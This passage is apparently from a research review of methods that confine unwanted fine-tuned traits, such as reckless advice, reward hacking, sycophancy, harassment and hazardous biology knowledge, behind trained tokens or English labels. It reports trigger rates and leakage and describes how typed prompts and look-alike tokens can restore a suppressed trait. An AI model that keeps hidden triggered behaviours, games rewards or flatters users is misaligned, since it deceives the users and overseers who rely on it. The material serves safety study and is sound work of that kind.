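| Ordinary inoculation prompting | 43.9% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Stratified, English label | 32.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
| Stratified, English label, with the token method's clean examples | 27.9% | 14.6% | 7.2% | 96.7% | 85.8% | 58.7% |
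| English label with a password | 4.0% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% |
| Trained token | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |

On Qwen, the trigger rate was 32.1% after the stratified English method and 0.1% after the token method. The additional clean examples explain little of this difference, since the trigger rate was still 27.9% when the English label was used with the same examples.

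Leakage was about the same for both kinds of label. With the same clean examples, the average danger of the sports advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.119 with the token and 0.128 with English on Qwen. On Gemma, it was 0.120 with the token and 0.106 with English. The token's main benefit was that users couldn't easily bring the trait back.

Typing the English label is a lenient test of the token method, because models trained with the token never saw that label in fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes therefore tried 21 typed prompts, including translations of the label, descriptions of the trait and look-alikes of the token. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised danger at most 0.02 above the original model's level under the same prompt. When an English label replaced the token, with the same clean examples, the increase was 0.17 to 0.51. The boundary was weaker on medical advice,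 where the increase with the token was 0.12 to 0.27. Stronger attacks partly restored the trait in some models.

The token method also lost some of the wanted trait on OLMo. Only 26.5% of its finance answers included history, compared with 53.3% for the English label with the same examples. The token seems to have taken on part of the wanted trait as well. In the fine-tuned OLMo, it raised the scores of words such as "originated" and "began", which often open a historical account.

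Deleting the trait avoids the need for a label. Africa and Holmes also tested GRAFT, which directs updates from harmful examples into separate parameters and then removes those parameters. GRAFT leaked less than the token method, but it kept the history in only 12.7% of Gemma's sports answers. The token method leaves the trait in the model, and the trait returned when the researchers put the token back.

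### Tasks where the token failed

The token method also worked on reward hacking. Qwen's trigger rate was 1.6% with the token method and 14.7% with the stratified English method. On Wichers and colleagues' task of cheating on programming problems, the trigger rate fell for Qwen and OLMo but remained high for Gemma.

Sycophancy appeared without any label. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time after the token method, 17.7% after the stratified English method and 29.8% without inoculation. Making a label impossible to type can't help when the model has learned the trait as part of its normal behaviour.

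The harassment task used the label "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:". Under this label, Gemma's harassment score was 0.13 before fine-tuning, 0.25 after the English method and 0.54 after the token method. Qwen and OLMo already wrote abusive replies under the label before fine-tuning, so some of their abuse afterwards was just instruction-following.

The token was also poorly trained for harassment. Its training pairs contrasted toxic replies with polite rewrites by another language model, so the answers differed in general style as well as hostility. Africa and Holmes suspect the token never separated hostility from style.

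### Prior meaning, learned meaning and what users can type

The trained token differs from an English label both in meaning and in whether users can type it. Africa and Holmes used two control tokens to separate these factors. Both went through the same fine-tuning and removal as the trained token, but not the first step, which teaches the trait.

The copied token kept the embeddings of "thing", which were also the trained token's starting point. Users couldn't type this token, but they could type "thing". On Qwen's sports task, typing the word raised danger 0.47 above the original model, almost as much as the 0.52 from the token itself. When the method used the trained token instead, no variant of "thing" raised danger by more than 0.01. An irrelevant prior meaning can thus let users trigger the behaviour with an ordinary word, and training on the trait prevented this.

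The other control token had random embeddings of typical length, so it wasn't a copy of any word. On Qwen, typing the letter "z" still raised danger by 0.27. Africa and Holmes conclude that the effect of untrained tokens comes largely from their form, a one-token system prompt. But on Gemma the random token came close to the trained one, so the value of training depended on the model.

They also trained the English label on the pairs used for the trained token. With the copied token included, this lets them compare every combination of typing and training. The results are averages over sports and finance on the three models.

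| Label | Can users type it? | Trained on the trait first? | Leakage | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | No | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English | Yes | Yes | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| Copied token | No | No | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| Trained token | No | Yes | 0.129 | 1.8% |

On Qwen's sports task, replacing the English label with an untrained token lowered the trigger rate from 17.9% to 2.0%. Training the token made almost no further difference, so the fall came mainly from removing the English label. Training did reduce leakage to about the level of an English label, and it stopped words such as "thing" from working as substitutes.

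The reduction in leakage is modest, and the results of different training runs overlapped in three of the six cases. The comparison with the trained English label is also uneven, because the label needed over a million trained parameters and the token only about 10,000.

Initialising the new token from a relevant word made the boundary worse. When the token started from "dangerous" instead of "thing", Gemma's trigger rate on sports rose from 5.6% to 23%, and the share of answers with history fell from 89% to 60%. English wording could elicit the unwanted trait because "dangerous" already had a relevant meaning.

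The trained token doesn't closely match an English meaning. Before fine-tuning, the English label raised the likelihood of a reckless answer relative to a safe one at least 55-fold. The trained token raised it only about two- to fivefold on Qwen and didn't raise it on Gemma. When asked for synonyms of the sports token, Qwen suggested some apt words, such as "risky", but Gemma suggested "understand" and OLMo suggested "entity". All three models could still use the token to recognise the trait.

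On Qwen's sports task, even the copied token, which had no training on the trait, had leakage of only 0.122, compared with 0.887 without inoculation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that inoculation works only by making the unwanted answers less surprising. The clean examples under other prompts probably account for much of the effect. A meaningless token can therefore confine a trait fairly well when the training data also include clean examples without the token.

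### A token for hazardous knowledge

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use a token to separate hazardous biological knowledge from ordinary biology. They first continue pretraining a model on biology papers, placing a new token before each sentence that a scoring method rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token comes just before the answer, and to refuse some of the same questions without it.

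They tested Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and on parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Training | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Marked text, answers with the token and refusals without it | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Training only on refusals made the model refuse many harmless questions. Learning the hazardous answers under the token made its refusals more selective. Lee and colleagues combined the reduction in accuracy on hazardous questions and the accuracy kept on ordinary virology into a score from 0 to 1. The marked sentences contributed to the improvement, since the score was 0.831 with the best amount of marking and 0.701 when the token appeared only in fine-tuning.

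Typing the token into a hazardous question did not make the model more likely to answer it. The model refused 86.3% of these questions without the token and 88.8% with it. When the tokenizer split the typed name into ordinary pieces, the refusal rate was 97.3%. During fine-tuning, the token always came directly before the answer, where users can't write in the intended system. The boundary thus depended on the token's position as well as the token itself.

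These results provide less evidence about prior meaning. The token started as the average of existing special tokens on Qwen, and as the average of eight biology words, such as "virus" and "pathogen", on Llama and Phi. Because the models also differed, their scores don't show which starting point was better.

### Why one boundary leaked and another mostly held

Africa and Holmes suggest that the quarantine token did worse because it lacked the fine-tuning step that binds a trait to a trained token. That can't explain the leak, because O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on harmful advice under prompts containing the quarantine token. There is still good evidence that the step matters. Africa and Holmes compared each model's hidden states under their trained token with those under about 1,040 typed prompts. Before fine-tuning, the token's state was near those of the typed prompts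 on Gemma and OLMo. Afterwards, it was clearly separate on all three models.

A more likely cause is the English wording around the quarantine token in training, to which the trait may have become partly attached. When Africa and Holmes appended a sentence containing their token to an English label, the trait stayed attached to the English, and Gemma's trigger rate on sports was 28%.

They also tried a label that placed the token inside a single English sentence, then prompted Qwen with that sentence, replacing the token with a look-alike. Danger was 0.71 when the original token was untrained and 0.12 when it was trained. Surrounding English is therefore a risk, but how the token acquired its meaning also matters. The quarantine documents linked their token to a research setting that is easy to describe in English, whereas the matched pairs linked the other token to the difference between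 reckless and careful answers.

The experiments also differ in their clean examples. Africa and Holmes used half of their fine-tuning examples to show careful answers under other prompts, including negations of the label. O'Brien and colleagues put every harmful-advice example under a quarantine prompt. Their model had seen ordinary conversations earlier, but this stage included no examples of safe advice under similar prompts that could have taught it that a phrase like "sandbox mode" shouldn't change its behaviour.

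The two experiments also used different models, data and tests, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. A direct test would use the midtrained quarantine token as the entire system prompt, with and without clean examples under other prompts. If "quarantine mode" still brought back harmful advice in both cases, the meaning learned from the documents would be the likely cause.
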